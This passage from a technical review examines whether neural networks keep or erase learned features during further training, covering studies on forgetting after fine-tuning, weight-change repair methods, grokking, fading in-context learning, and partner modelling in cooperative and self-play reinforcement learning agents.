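where the dot over $h_a$ means rate of change and $\bar\delta_B$ is the average error. The first expression is the overlap formula again, applied to hidden states. The second follows because the random parts of two keys are almost at right angles in a space of many dimensions, so any two keys overlap by about $\alpha$. All old facts therefore move in the same direction at the same speed, a movement that Palit and colleagues call the common shift.

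The shift is large only if the errors on the new facts are in the same direction. At the start of fine-tuning, the network's guesses about new people are spread over both halves of the answers, but the correct answers are all in one half, so every new fact pushes probability towards that half. If the new answers come from both halves, these pushes mostly cancel.

The common shift also happens much faster than the learning of individual facts. The simulations used 128 new facts and an $\alpha$ of 0.5. A new fact's own error enters its hidden state with a weight of 1/128, while the errors' common part enters every hidden state with a weight of 0.5, which is 64 times as large.

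As a result, the network gave answers from the wrong half when asked about group A. At the lowest point it recalled only 17% of A's facts. But it still ranked the right answer above every other answer in A's half for 93% of A's facts, so the differences between the facts had survived.

#### Why normalisation reverses the shift

The recovery depends on the normalisation step. Because this step fixes the length of the hidden state, a larger shared part shrinks the part that identifies the individual fact. After normalisation, the individual part is 71% of the full length if the two parts were equally long, and 32% if the shared part was three times as long.

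Let $s$ be the size of the common shift, $\sigma$ the size of the individual part and $d$ the number of dimensions. Assuming for simplicity that $s$ and $\sigma$ are the same for all new facts, Palit and colleagues derive

$$\dot s=\alpha\sqrt{d}\;\frac{\sigma\,(\sigma\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}-s\,\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}})}{(s^2+\sigma^2)^{3/2}}$$

The quantity $\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ measures how strongly the shared direction favours the correct new answers over the network's current guesses, and $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ measures the same for the individual parts. At first $\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$ is positive, because the shift moves guesses into the correct half. It soon drops close to zero, because a shift that is the same for every fact can't pick out the correct answer within that half.

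From then on, the sign of $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ determines whether $s$ grows or shrinks. Early in fine-tuning, the individual parts of the new facts strongly favour wrong answers, so $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ is negative. Training lowers the loss by making the shared part large enough to outweigh them, so $s$ grows. Once the network has learned the individual facts, $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ becomes positive. The large shared part now obscures correct information, so training shrinks it for both old and new facts. Without normalisation, the equation reduces to $\dot s=\alpha\bar\gamma_{\text{sh}}$, which has no term that reverses the shift, and in the simulations the old facts never recovered.

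The timing in the transformer fits this account. Changing the learning rate and batch size moved the lowest point from step 34 to as late as step 100, but the model had always learned 36% to 44% of the new facts by then. With a quarter as many new people, the figure was 89%, because the turning point depends on when $\bar\gamma_{\text{ind}}$ changes sign, not on a fixed percentage of facts learned.

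#### Why the later loss lasts

The approximation $-\alpha\bar\delta_B$ leaves out the small overlaps between the random parts of the keys. These overlaps gradually move each old fact in its own direction. The equation for this drift has no term that depends on how far a fact has already moved, so nothing pulls the fact back, and the drift builds up for as long as the new facts produce errors. The drift also favours particular wrong answers. When the network recalled an old fact incorrectly, it gave the answer of the new fact with the most similar key twice as often as the answer of a random new fact.

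Two interventions in the simple network confirm that the common shift and the drift are separate. Blocking the shared direction at every training step prevented the collapse, but after 5,000 steps recall of the old facts was no better than without the block (45% against 51%). Replaying 16 of the 128 old facts raised the lowest recall of the other 112 from 17% to 50%, but raised their final recall only from 54% to 62%. A small amount of replay may therefore make forgetting look solved in a short run while the network continues to lose individual facts.

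Recovery is incomplete for two further reasons. The training signal that reverses the shift weakens as the errors on the new facts disappear, so some of the shift remains. The output layer also becomes biased toward the new answers, and nothing reverses this bias. Freezing that layer raised the recovered accuracy from 56% to 61%.

### Removing one direction of the weight change

Palit and colleagues next tested a pretrained language model, OLMo 2 1B, which has about a billion weights. The old facts were 422 items of general knowledge, and the model at first answered 87% of them correctly. They then fine-tuned it on one of two kinds of new facts. One kind gave the randomly assigned employers, birth cities, citizenships and languages of 250 invented people, and the other linked real products to manufacturers that the model couldn't yet name. None of the new answers began with the same token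 as an old one.

Recall of the old facts first rose to about 93%, although none of them appeared in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, the model had often ranked the right answer above all other answers but given a higher probability to continuing the sentence some other way. Recall rose because the new documents always stated an answer at that point, which taught the model to do the same.

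With invented people, recall fell to 28% by step 80, partly recovered as the model learned the new facts, and later eroded. With real products, recall never recovered and kept falling even after the model had learned every new fact. Palit and colleagues explain that a product's type is a clue to its manufacturer, as a car's name is to its carmaker, whereas the invented people's employers were random. With products, a shared direction can therefore keep helping the model choose among the new answers, so training does not push the model to undo the shift.

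To test whether the old facts were still there, they edited the weights. The change in a weight matrix during fine-tuning can be written as a sum of simple patterns:

$$\Delta W=\sum_i s_i\,u_i v_i^{\top}$$

Each pattern responds to one direction $v_i$ in the layer's input and adds one direction $u_i$ to its output, with a strength $s_i$ called its singular value. Because a common shift changes the output in the same way for every fact, it should dominate the strongest pattern, the top singular direction. Palit and colleagues subtracted that pattern from the change in each of 112 matrices. The pattern made up only about 15% of the squared size of a typical change. Removing a random pattern of the same size made no difference to recall, so the table gives a single figure for recall without the edit and recall after this control edit.

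| New facts | Step | Old facts recalled without the edit | Old facts recalled with the edit | New facts recalled, without → with the edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 3% → 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 90% → 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 46% → 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 100% → 66% |

The edit also removed some new knowledge, so it might only have returned the model to an earlier point in training. Palit and colleagues checked this by comparing the edited model with the unedited one at the point in training when it recalled the same share of the new product facts. Both recalled 34% of these, but the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited one 73%.

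This edit requires the original weights, because the top direction is computed from $\Delta W$, the difference between the model after and before fine-tuning. Its success is still good evidence that the fine-tuned weights retained the old facts. In each matrix, the edit adds the same output direction for every fact and varies only its strength, so it could hardly reinsert hundreds of separate answers. The evidence is even clearer in the small transformer, where subtracting the average change in the outputs for each type of question removed the collapse entirely. That average contains nothing that distinguishes one person's birthplace from another's.

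The product experiment suggests that, in studies of agent models, a lack of spontaneous recovery is not evidence of erasure if every example in the new training rewards the same kind of answer. Under such training, a model of Noor's beliefs could stay hidden however long the run lasts.

Palit and colleagues say that their simple network is deliberately extreme and that recovery driven by normalisation is probably weaker with real data, though the collapse may be more general. They tested only one pretrained model, and their two kinds of new facts differ in other ways besides how much the subjects reveal about the answers. The study also deals with separate facts, whereas an agent model is a skill with many uses, and nobody has shown that those uses would shift together in the same way.

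### Repairs that bring back the original model

*Spectral Unforgetting* (Abro and Tahir, 2026) proposes a way to repair a fine-tuned model without retraining it, which also works on the singular directions of the weight change. Abro and Tahir assume that the strong directions carry the new task, and that the many weak ones are mostly training noise that damages the model's other abilities. For each square weight matrix, their method keeps the directions whose singular values are more than about 2.86 times the median, discards the rest, and adds what remains of the change to the original weights.

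The repair was tested on two small models, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, each fine-tuned separately on seven tasks. The 14 resulting models were scored on nine other benchmarks. Fine-tuning had lowered 30 of the 126 scores by at least 3 percentage points and raised 55 by at least as much. The largest drop came from training on medical questions, which cut a Qwen model's score on school mathematics from 93.0% to 1.1%. The repair undid 88% of that loss, bringing the score back to about 82%. On average, it undid 81% of the damage while keeping 73% of the incidental gains and 97% of the performance on the new task. It also restored much of the safety training that fine-tuning had unintentionally weakened. One Qwen model refused 96% of harmful requests before fine-tuning, 81% after it and 94.5% after the repair.

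The strength of a direction alone doesn't identify the harmful part of a weight change. The method keeps the strongest directions, while Palit and colleagues' edit removes the strongest one and leaves the others, but the two were applied after different kinds of fine-tuning. A short run on new facts with similar answers produces one dominant shift, which causes most of the early damage. In longer training on a broad task, the strong directions may contain most of what the model was supposed to learn.

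Both edits move the weights back towards the original. This is probably the main reason that lost skills return with Abro and Tahir's method. They compared it with WiSE-FT, which takes a weighted average of the original and fine-tuned weights. Averaging undid 76% of the damage, nearly as much as their method, and did slightly better on the four largest losses. The main advantage of their more selective method is that it keeps more of the gains from fine-tuning.

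The result is limited evidence about forgetting. The repair starts from the original weights, so it could restore a skill that fine-tuning had completely erased, and it does not show whether the fine-tuned model still held the lost skills. It does show that one network can keep the old skills and perform the new task, so specialisation did not require the loss.

Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HyperRepair*, leave the fine-tuned weights as they are. They attach a small side network that reads the model's hidden states and adds a correction just before the output:

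$$h_{\text{repaired}}=h+\lambda(x)\,h_{\text{side}}$$

The gate $\lambda(x)$ should be close to 1 when the prompt $x$ is a general question and close to 0 when it belongs to the task the model was fine-tuned on. A second network generates the weights of the side network from a "fingerprint", the average difference in hidden activity between the fine-tuned and the original model on 150 general prompts.

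Tang and colleagues must first train repairs for nine fine-tuned versions of the same original model, using general questions with correct answers. They can then repair another version, fine-tuned on a new task, without examples from that task. For six such versions based on Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the repairs brought the average on 15 general tests to 93.4% of the original models' level and kept 99.5% of the performance on the new tasks.

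Some of that improvement was new learning rather than recovery. On one test, a Qwen model scored 51.4% originally, 59.9% after fine-tuning and 70.4% after the repair. The fingerprint also contributed less than the design might suggest. The three repaired Qwen models averaged 61.2% on the general tests, up from 54.0% before the repair. When all three shared one side network and used no fingerprints, the average was only 2.2 points lower, so about 70% of the gain needed no information about how a particular model had changed.

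Other scores are hard to explain without latent retention. After Tang and colleagues fine-tuned a Qwen model to sort short voice commands, its score on a mathematics test fell from 39.3% to zero. The repair raised it to 35.8%. The side network is about 0.13% the size of the main model, so it is unlikely to have supplied the mathematics itself. It more probably restored the tendency to write out a solution and drew on calculations that the fine-tuned model could still perform.

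However, retention was almost guaranteed in this experiment because Tang and colleagues fine-tuned with LoRA, which adds a small set of weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Switching off the added weights would have restored the original model exactly. Fine-tuning all the weights would be a harder test. That test would also need a control in which a side network of the same size is added to a model that never learned mathematics, to show how much of the score could come from the repair alone.

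## What networks do with features a task makes irrelevant

Most forgetting studies replace one task with another, which usually changes the inputs too. Experiments that keep a feature in the input but make it useless for the objective are closer to the case where agents are present but irrelevant. However, few of these experiments start with a network that has already learned the feature.

### Colour, shape and texture

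In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) generated images of objects that varied independently in shape, texture and colour, and trained image networks to name one of the three. A network that named shapes saw each shape in many colours, so colour was always visible but did not help it identify the shape. Hermann and Lampinen then used linear probes to read out all three features from the upper layers of both the trained networks and an untrained one.

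Probes could decode a lot of information from the network before training. In an untrained AlexNet, an older image network, a probe on the last convolutional layer could identify colour perfectly. On a second set of images, in which many small letters formed one large letter, probes on that layer identified the large letter and the small letter each more than 60% of the time, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Training made the relevant feature easier to decode, unless probes already decoded it perfectly. Irrelevant features became harder to decode, but probes still identified them at rates above chance.

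Training could make even a useful feature less decodable. When shape and colour both predicted the answer perfectly, colour became almost perfectly decodable, while shape became less decodable in some layers than before training. Colour had already been easier to decode than shape in the untrained network. Training might weaken an agent model in the same way if, say, every fast partner in the cooking game wore a red apron, since the network could then use the apron's colour instead of tracking the partner's speed.

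Hermann and Lampinen also tested a feature that is harder to compute, an "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two conditions holds. Noor's belief has this form if the stories vary which of two milks she pours and whether she sees someone swap it for the other. She believes the pitcher holds almond milk if she poured almond and saw no swap, or poured oat and saw one, so neither fact alone predicts her belief.

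In a small network trained on strings of ones and zeros, probes could decode an easy feature fairly well even when it was irrelevant. They could reliably decode a hard feature only when the network was using it, and nonlinear probes did little better. Yet probes could still decode individual digits from the irrelevant part of the input with about 80% accuracy, so the network kept information about the digits without combining it into the hard feature.

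By analogy, a network might keep track of what Noor poured and saw but not of what she believes. However, these networks started from random weights and had never computed the hard feature, so the result shows that training does not build a hard feature the task does not require, not that it removes an existing one. A follow-up, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), identifies the order of learning as another influence on representations, which is a further reason not to equate the two cases.

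### Grammar that a language task does not need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, asked whether a probe's success at finding information in a network shows that the network's task required it. They trained networks, of a kind that predates today's language models, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. For one version of the task, they kept only sentence pairs with past-tense main verbs, so tense could not help with the answer. A second version had only singular subjects, and a third had only singular objects. They trained other networks on the same number of ordinary pairs, in which these properties varied.

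The table shows how well probes then recovered each property from one type of network, which averages its internal states over the words of a sentence. Guessing would score 50%.

| Property | Varied in training | Constant in training | Constant in training, random initial word vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9% | 82.8% | 63.1% |
| Subject singular or plural | 79.5% | 78.8% | 69.1% |
| Object singular or plural | 76.1% | 75.5% | 63.8% |

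The first two columns are nearly identical, differing by at most 2.6 points across all four types of network. Ravichander and colleagues conclude that a probe's success does not show what a network relies on.

The third column bears more directly on forgetting. In the first two columns, the networks started with word vectors (lists of numbers that represent words) already trained on other text, and these vectors kept changing during the new training. In the third column, the vectors started out random. The networks in the second and third columns therefore had the same later training, but only those in the second started with trained vectors. The gap of roughly 10 to 20 points between them reflects information from earlier training that remained after training on a task that didn't require it.

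But a property that never varies in training is more like an absent feature than an irrelevant one. Ravichander and colleagues therefore also built an artificial task in which the irrelevant property varied at random. Networks judged whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and half the strings contained a *c* after the first position. Probes detected the *c* well above chance. The probes did worse on smaller networks, even though those networks performed the task just as well, which suggests that networks with spare capacity retain irrelevant information.

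These findings are compatible with the suppression Hermann and Lampinen found, because the two studies use different baselines. Suppose guessing scores 50%, a probe on the untrained network scores 85%, and the same kind of probe scores 70% after training. Training has lowered the probe's accuracy by 15 points, but it is still 20 points above chance. This partial loss also fits the two-weight calculation, in which part of an irrelevant feature can remain until something other than the gradient removes it.

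### How weight decay removes a memorised solution

Weight decay can remove features that a task makes irrelevant, as research on grokking shows. In grokking, a network first memorises its training examples, and its performance on new ones jumps only much later. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, using a small transformer that learned addition modulo 113, which works like addition on a clock with 113 hours. They trained the network on 30% of all possible pairs of numbers.

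They worked out the general method that the network eventually learned. It turns each number into an angle on a circle and adds the angles. For inputs $a$ and $b$, it scores each possible answer $c$ by adding up terms of the form

$$\cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

for five different values of $w$. All five terms reach their maximum when $c$ is the right answer. For other answers, they largely cancel.

Nanda and colleagues could therefore remove these terms from the output at any point in training and see how much the network depended on them. Until step 1,400, the network only memorised the training pairs. From then until step 9,400, the general method grew, but the network still failed on new pairs. Between steps 9,400 and 14,000, a phase they call cleanup, the memorised solution disappeared and performance on new pairs suddenly improved.

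The memorised solution disappeared even though it still gave correct answers on the training pairs, because the general method gave the same answers with smaller weights. Weight decay can remove a mechanism completely in this way. If a signal passes through two weights, its strength is their product, while weight decay in effect penalises the sum of their squares, so the smallest possible penalty is proportional to the signal's strength. Suppose one unit of signal incurs a penalty of 10 through memorisation and 4 through the general method. Producing half of it each way incurs a penalty of 7, and every further shift towards the general method lowers the penalty, until nothing of the memorised solution remains.

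Weight decay was very strong in this experiment. A weight with no gradient lost 0.1% of its size at every step, a thousand times the rate in the earlier short fine-tuning run. Over the 4,600 steps of cleanup, it would have shrunk to 1% of its starting size. With weaker decay, grokking took much longer, and without any form of regularisation (a penalty or other constraint on the weights), it did not happen.

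*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how networks work internally, credits Varma and colleagues (2023) with explaining grokking as a competition between mechanisms that differ in efficiency. According to the review, they also correctly predicted "ungrokking", in which a network loses a general solution it had found. Efficiency therefore doesn't always favour the more general mechanism.

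### In-context learning that fades

A mechanism can also fade without weight decay. In-context learning is a network's ability to pick up a pattern from examples in its input, with no change to its weights. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) gave networks eight labelled images of handwritten characters, followed by a ninth image to label. Three of the eight showed the same character as the ninth. A network could label the ninth by copying the label of a matching image or by memorising the labels of all 1,600 characters, which stayed the same throughout training. To test for copying, the researchers replaced the labels with randomly assigned zeros and ones, so that memorised labels were useless.

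The networks learned to copy, which was enough to solve every training example, but the ability later faded while the training loss kept falling. The decline took a long time. An earlier study with the same set-up stopped after 500,000 steps, before copying peaked, whereas most of the new runs lasted 50 million steps. Deeper networks lost the ability at a similar rate.

Moderate L2 regularisation, a penalty on squared weights that is closely related to weight decay, seemed to prevent the fading throughout the runs. Memorisation tended to fade instead. Singh and colleagues infer that copying requires smaller weights than memorising the labels. In grokking, too, the penalty removed the mechanism with the larger weights. If a new task can be solved with either an agent model or a simpler cue, weight decay might therefore preserve or remove the agent model, depending on which solution requires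 larger weights.

Without the penalty, competition for space in the network's internal activity probably causes the fading. Wider networks, which have more of that space, were slower to lose the ability to copy. To check whether width simply made copying easier, Singh and colleagues trained networks on data that only copying could solve, and found that greater width brought no consistent benefit.

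#### What the winning mechanism kept

In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) later traced the change inside a transformer with only two attention layers. A hybrid strategy replaced copying. The network still picked one of the labels in its input, but it chose the label it had memorised for that character, whichever image the label stood beside.

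To copy a label, the first layer attaches information about each image to the label that follows it, and the second layer finds the label with the matching image and copies it to the output. As the hybrid strategy took over, the first layer changed but the second stayed nearly the same. When the researchers put the final second layer into copies of the network saved earlier in training, those copies behaved almost as before, except for those saved at the very start.

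They summarise this in a small mathematical model. The vector $a$ stands for the part that only copying uses, $d$ for the part that only the hybrid uses, and $b$ and $c$ for shared parts. Stars mark the ideal values, and the loss is

$$\big(\lVert a^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-a\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\mu\big)\,\lVert d^*\!\otimes b^*\!\otimes c^*-d\otimes b\otimes c\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert a\otimes d\rVert^2$$

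The symbol $\otimes$ multiplies every entry of one vector by every entry of the next, so each strategy needs all three of its parts. $\mu$ is an error that copying cannot remove, and $\alpha$ sets the penalty for keeping both $a$ and $d$. If $\mu$ and $\alpha$ are both positive, the loss is lowest when $a$ is zero and the other three vectors have their ideal values. Training then removes only $a$, the part used by copying alone. In simulations, $a$ is shorter than $d$ and so faster to learn, which is why copying appears first and then fades. The model assumes the competition between $a$ and $d$ rather than explaining it.

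If $\mu$ is zero, the faster strategy remains dominant permanently. This suggested preserving copying by making the matching image in the input identical to the one the network had to label. Matching then became easier, and copying persisted in both small and large networks.

The surviving second layer also made copying easier to relearn. On data that only copying could solve, a network trained from scratch made very slow progress, while one given the final second layer and output weights from the ordinary run learned quickly. This advantage need not come from memory of copying, because weights from a network trained only on data where copying was useless also helped, if the researchers took them from the middle of its training. Weights from later in that run did not help, so long, specialised training can make even a shared part unfit for its other use.

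Singh and colleagues also continued training that second network on the original data, which allowed both strategies. If the hybrid was already fully formed, copying did not appear. Further training may likewise fail to rebuild an agent model in a network that already has a good substitute, even when the data would allow it.

### Specialised units and entangled skills

Miao and Dobs (2025), in *Competitive Retraining Reveals the Resilience and Reallocation of Functional Specialization*, tested whether a network depends on the particular units that specialise in a skill. Their image network recognised both faces and objects. In its last convolutional layer, they identified the 20% of units that mattered most for each task. Switching off the face units reduced accuracy on faces from 92.5% to 30.5%. Retraining on faces restored it fully, even when those units stayed off. Object recognition declined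 only when the retraining left out objects.

When Miao and Dobs switched the units off only at the start, the object units largely resumed their old role. The face units resumed theirs more fully when the network retrained on both tasks than on faces alone. Competition between two tasks that are both still in training therefore seems to favour reusing old units, unlike competition between two solutions to the same task. When the face units stayed off, the network recovered without taking over the object units, though Miao and Dobs did not identify which units it used instead. A skill that returns in a recovery test can therefore do so without its old mechanism.

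Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tried to remove one skill while keeping another. Their small networks learned to tell whether the number of ones at certain positions in a string was odd or even. Extra digits at the start of the string indicated which positions to count. Some questions involved one group of three positions, and others combined three groups.

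The researchers deleted the neurons that mattered least for one combined skill, then retrained the network for 1,000 steps. Even when they deleted as many neurons as they could while preserving that skill, they could often partly recover a second combined skill they had meant to remove. Since 1,000 steps is too few to learn such a skill from nothing, some of the old mechanism must have survived. How much survived depended heavily on the network's random starting weights, and some networks lost the unwanted skill permanently.

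Michaud and colleagues explain that a skill is often spread over many neurons that also serve other skills. They found signs of this in Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model they cut down to specialise in Python code. After some retraining, deleting randomly chosen parts worked as well as deleting the parts that seemed least important for Python. They did not test which other skills the smaller models kept.

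In the small networks, a stronger method did remove the unwanted skill. Michaud and colleagues trained for 10,000 steps on the wanted skill alone and added a penalty called group lasso,

$$R=\sum_g\sqrt{\sum_{i\in g}\theta_i^2}$$

where each group $g$ contains all the weights $\theta_i$ going into and out of one neuron. The pull of weight decay weakens as a weight shrinks, but the pull of this penalty on a neuron stays constant, so it can push all of the neuron's weights to zero. After this training, the unwanted skill could not be recovered, however many or few neurons the researchers deleted.

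This closely parallels the case of an agent whose mind has become irrelevant to the task, because the digits the unwanted skill needed were still in the input and still varied, but no question was about them. It is also the strongest evidence here that further training can erase a learned skill, although the extra 10,000 steps may have contributed as well as the penalty.

The same study suggests that an erased skill may be hard to relearn if its component skills are gone too. In a version with four groups of four positions, 27 of 40 networks learned the combined skill when training also included the simple skills, but none of 40 learned it from combined questions alone, even after two billion examples.

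### Conditions for removal and survival

Networks usually only partly suppressed features that a task had merely made irrelevant. They removed features thoroughly only under additional conditions, such as the very strong weight decay in grokking, the penalty on whole neurons, or tens of millions of training steps in which another mechanism took over the same function. Few of these conditions hold in a short fine-tuning run, but a long run at pretraining scale could combine steady weight decay with plenty of time for a more efficient substitute to develop.

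Features survived best when a task still in training used them, as with the second attention layer. The cooking agent whose partner works at a separate stove will therefore probably keep some features that model its partner and lose others. It still has to avoid collisions, so training should maintain the features that track the partner's position and movements. Avoiding collisions doesn't require an estimate of how fast the partner cooks or a model of what the partner believes, so it wouldn't help maintain either. If only these disappear, the agent should relearn them faster than an agent that has never seen a partner, but perhaps no faster than an agent that has only ever had to avoid colliding with a partner.

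## Models of other agents in reinforcement learning

The cooking agent in the examples so far comes from Mon-Williams and colleagues, who studied when a network starts to model its partner without being told to. Their experiments are good evidence about how such a model forms. The closest evidence about whether it survives once it is no longer useful in later training comes from agents that kept training after an opponent or partner had left.

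### How the cooking agent learns about its partner

The agent is a small recurrent network that plays Overcooked-AI, carrying a memory state of 128 numbers from one step to the next. Its partner consists of two frozen networks, one that puts ingredients into the pot and one that serves.

Mon-Williams and colleagues varied a partner's speed at each job by making it wait between actions. In training, the wait was 1, 2, 3, 4, 7 or 9 time steps, drawn separately for the two jobs. Test partners had waits of 0, 2, 3, 8 or 10 steps, so most of them were new to the agent. The agent could change its partner's job at any moment, so it benefited from knowing what the partner was good at.

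The agent was rewarded for delivering soups and, only early in training, for steps such as putting onions in the pot. Nothing in the reward or the network's design referred to the partner's abilities, whereas the network in *Machine Theory of Mind* had separate modules for modelling others and was trained directly to predict them. With new partners, the cooking agent made more soup than either a network without memory or a recurrent agent that had trained with only one partner. It was also better at giving partners the job they did faster.

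To find out which pressures produce a partner model, Mon-Williams and colleagues trained recurrent agents under three conditions:

- **Full:** the agent met many different partners and chose their jobs.
- **Single partner:** the agent trained with the same partner throughout.
- **No influence:** the agent met many partners but could not choose their jobs. The partner changed jobs halfway, so the agent could observe it at both.

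The trained agents then played 20 games with each of 46 partners in each of five kitchens, for a total of 4,600 games per condition. Linear probes estimated the partner's two speeds from the agent's memory state, averaged from the start of the game up to a given moment. At the start, they were no more accurate than a probe trained on random numbers. Their accuracy rose during the game in all three conditions and ended highest in the full condition.

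The other two conditions gave a surprising result. Agents that had encountered many partners but could not direct them encoded the partners' speeds less well than agents that had encountered only one. Experience with varied partners was therefore not enough to produce a good partner model, because the agent also needed a use for what it could learn about them.

Even in the no-influence condition, a partner's speed mattered somewhat, because an agent with a slow server could still serve more soup itself. The condition weakened the incentive to model the partner but did not remove it, which may be one reason the probes still found some information.

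#### How far to trust the comparison

The comparison is less firm than the number of games makes it look, because the 20 repetitions vary the starting position, not the trained network. For each kitchen, Mon-Williams and colleagues ran the training five times and kept the agent with the highest score, so each condition apparently rests on one network per kitchen. Different random starting weights might have produced better or worse partner models.

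The probes were trained on 16 of the 20 games with each partner and tested on the other four, so the test did not measure generalisation to new partners. Random numbers are also a weaker baseline than the memory state of an untrained network.

Comparing the conditions with one another avoids part of this problem, but each agent played its own games. An agent that assigns serving to a fast partner sees more soup leave the kitchen, and that alone could make the partner's speed easier to decode. Showing all the agents the same recorded games would remove this difference.

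In *Do deep reinforcement learning agents model intentions?* (2018), three agents moved towards landmarks, and a linear readout of one agent's network predicted where the other two would end up. It was right 50–70% of the time from the first hidden layer, more often than from the agent's observations. A hidden layer computed from the observations can't hold more information than they do, so the network must have put the information into a more usable form. The second hidden layer gave worse predictions than the first, and the agent's chosen actions didn't predict the others' destinations at all, so a probe near the output would have missed most of the network's information about the other agents.

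#### When the incentive disappears

Fairly small changes to a game can remove the incentive to model a partner. The cooking agent originally waited two steps between actions, and when Mon-Williams and colleagues made it faster, it settled on a way of playing that did not depend on the partner at all. Tomilin, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2025) describe a similar failure in *MEAL*, a set of tests for agents that learn a series of cooperative tasks. One agent does all the cooking while the other wanders about, because once solo work earns enough reward, training puts little pressure on the second agent to find a role.

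A developer might therefore accidentally remove an assistant's need to model other agents. If further training makes the assistant good enough to finish a task alone, its reward may stop depending on what its collaborators can do, even though they are still there.

#### A new partner in the middle of a game

Mon-Williams and colleagues also tested whether an agent could revise its view of a partner. They trained another agent on 600-step games, and in half of these a different partner took over between 30% and 70% of the way through. In the test games, the first partner was fast with ingredients and slow at serving, and the partner that replaced it at step 300 had the opposite strengths.

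Soup production recovered after the switch to a second partner in all three kitchens tested. The agent had the first partner mostly handle ingredients and the second mostly serve. Its memory state also came to resemble the states from games played entirely with a partner of the second kind.

The agent's weights did not change during these games, so replacing the old estimate was not catastrophic forgetting. *Machine Theory of Mind* distinguishes a network's *general* theory of mind, which is what its weights encode about agents as a whole, from its *agent-specific* theory of mind, which is what it infers about one agent from watching it. The cooking agent used its general knowledge to replace one specific estimate with another. Continued training could damage that general knowledge, and without it the agent couldn't estimate any partner's speeds.

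In a further experiment, agents saw only their own square of the kitchen, their orientation and what they were holding. Their partners handled ingredients and differed in how often they acted at random. With new partners, these "blind" agents averaged 9.43 soups per game, compared with 5.8 for a recurrent agent trained with one partner and 1.08 for a network without memory. Mon-Williams and colleagues conclude that even blind agents model their partners. The scores are weaker evidence for this than the probes, because a simple rule such as "fetch onions if the pot stays empty" might also do well with both good and bad partners.

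#### Formation and survival are different questions

Each agent in the three-way comparison trained under one condition from the start, so the experiment shows when a partner model forms. It doesn't show whether an agent from the full condition would keep its model if it lost the power to assign jobs, and with it the incentive to model its partner. Hermann and Lampinen's finding about hard features that a task doesn't need has the same limitation.

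If someone took away the agent's influence and kept training it, the new objective would put less pressure on it to maintain its partner model. The no-influence agents suggest that this training would not rebuild a good one.

### A decodable intention that did not steer behaviour

The 2026 blog post *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?* describes a small experiment by Cao that tested whether an agent uses the information a probe can find. Two agents started at the bottom of a nine-by-seven grid and had to reach separate goals at the top through three corridors. Each agent received information about its own goal but not the other's. They were penalized if they collided in a corridor, so each could benefit from working out where the other was heading.

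Cao trained probes to predict the partner's corridor from the agent's memory state. Their F1 score rose from 0.344 at the start, about chance level, to 0.903 by the fifth step. Cao then added the probe's direction for a given corridor to the memory state during play, to make the agent "believe" that its partner was going there. This slightly shifted the probabilities of the agent's next action but did not change its route. Only the direction for the right-hand corridor had a larger effect than a random change, and that effect was only 1.35 times as large.

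Cao favors the explanation that the agent uses the information but reads it from directions other than the one the probe found. The agent may also make little use of the information, or the probe may have mostly found the partner's position. By the fifth step on such a small grid, the partner may already be close to its corridor, and the post reports no probe on the raw observations that would rule this out.

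Both agents also ran on the same weights, and Cao warns that this could explain why the partner's intention was decodable. A network that controls both agents has to represent "my goal is the left corridor" for each of them in turn, so a probe for the partner's goal might pick up features used for the agent's own planning rather than for modelling anyone else. The experiment is small and informal, but it points to a problem for studies of forgetting, because a variable that never affected behaviour could remain decodable after further training even if no agent model survived.

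### Opponents that drop out of self-play

In self-play, an agent learns a game by playing against its current self. As it improves, its earlier versions disappear from the training data, so it no longer needs to know how they play. DeepMind (2019) named forgetting as the most important known drawback of this method. The agent may keep improving yet forget how to beat an earlier version of itself.

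Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues measured this in *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2019), while developing AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft II. They compared ways of choosing opponents in a simplified version of their set-up. Elo rates general playing strength. The last column gives the win rate against whichever past version the agent did worst against, averaged over training.

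| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Current self only | 1,519 | 46% |
| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, mostly the hardest | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current self, half hardest past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Self-play alone produced a rating almost as high as the best mixture did, but on average there was a past version that beat the agent more than half the time. Measuring only general strength would not have revealed this problem.

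AlphaStar's full training therefore used a league of saved copies, which grew to almost 900 players over 44 days. Vinyals and colleagues gave their main agents 35% self-play and 50% games against past players. The remaining 15% went to old versions the agent could no longer beat and to former "exploiters", agents trained to find its weaknesses. When agent $A$ played a past player, the chance of drawing opponent $B$ was

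$$\frac{f(P[A\text{ beats }B])}{\sum_C f(P[A\text{ beats }C])},\qquad f(x)=(1-x)^p$$

where the sum runs over all the candidate opponents $C$, and $p$ sets how strongly the choice favours hard ones. Suppose $p$ is 2 and the agent beats three old opponents 100%, 80% and 40% of the time. Their weights are 0, 0.04 and 0.36, so the agent never meets the first, meets the second in 10% of these games and the third in 90%.

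The league is a form of replay that uses whole opponents instead of stored examples. The agent plays no games against opponents it always beats, so the league starts to protect a skill only after the agent has begun to lose it. This can work well if the skill is still latent and a few games bring it back. The strongest mixture of players at any time consisted mainly of recent ones, which suggests that the league also prevented most of the cycling.

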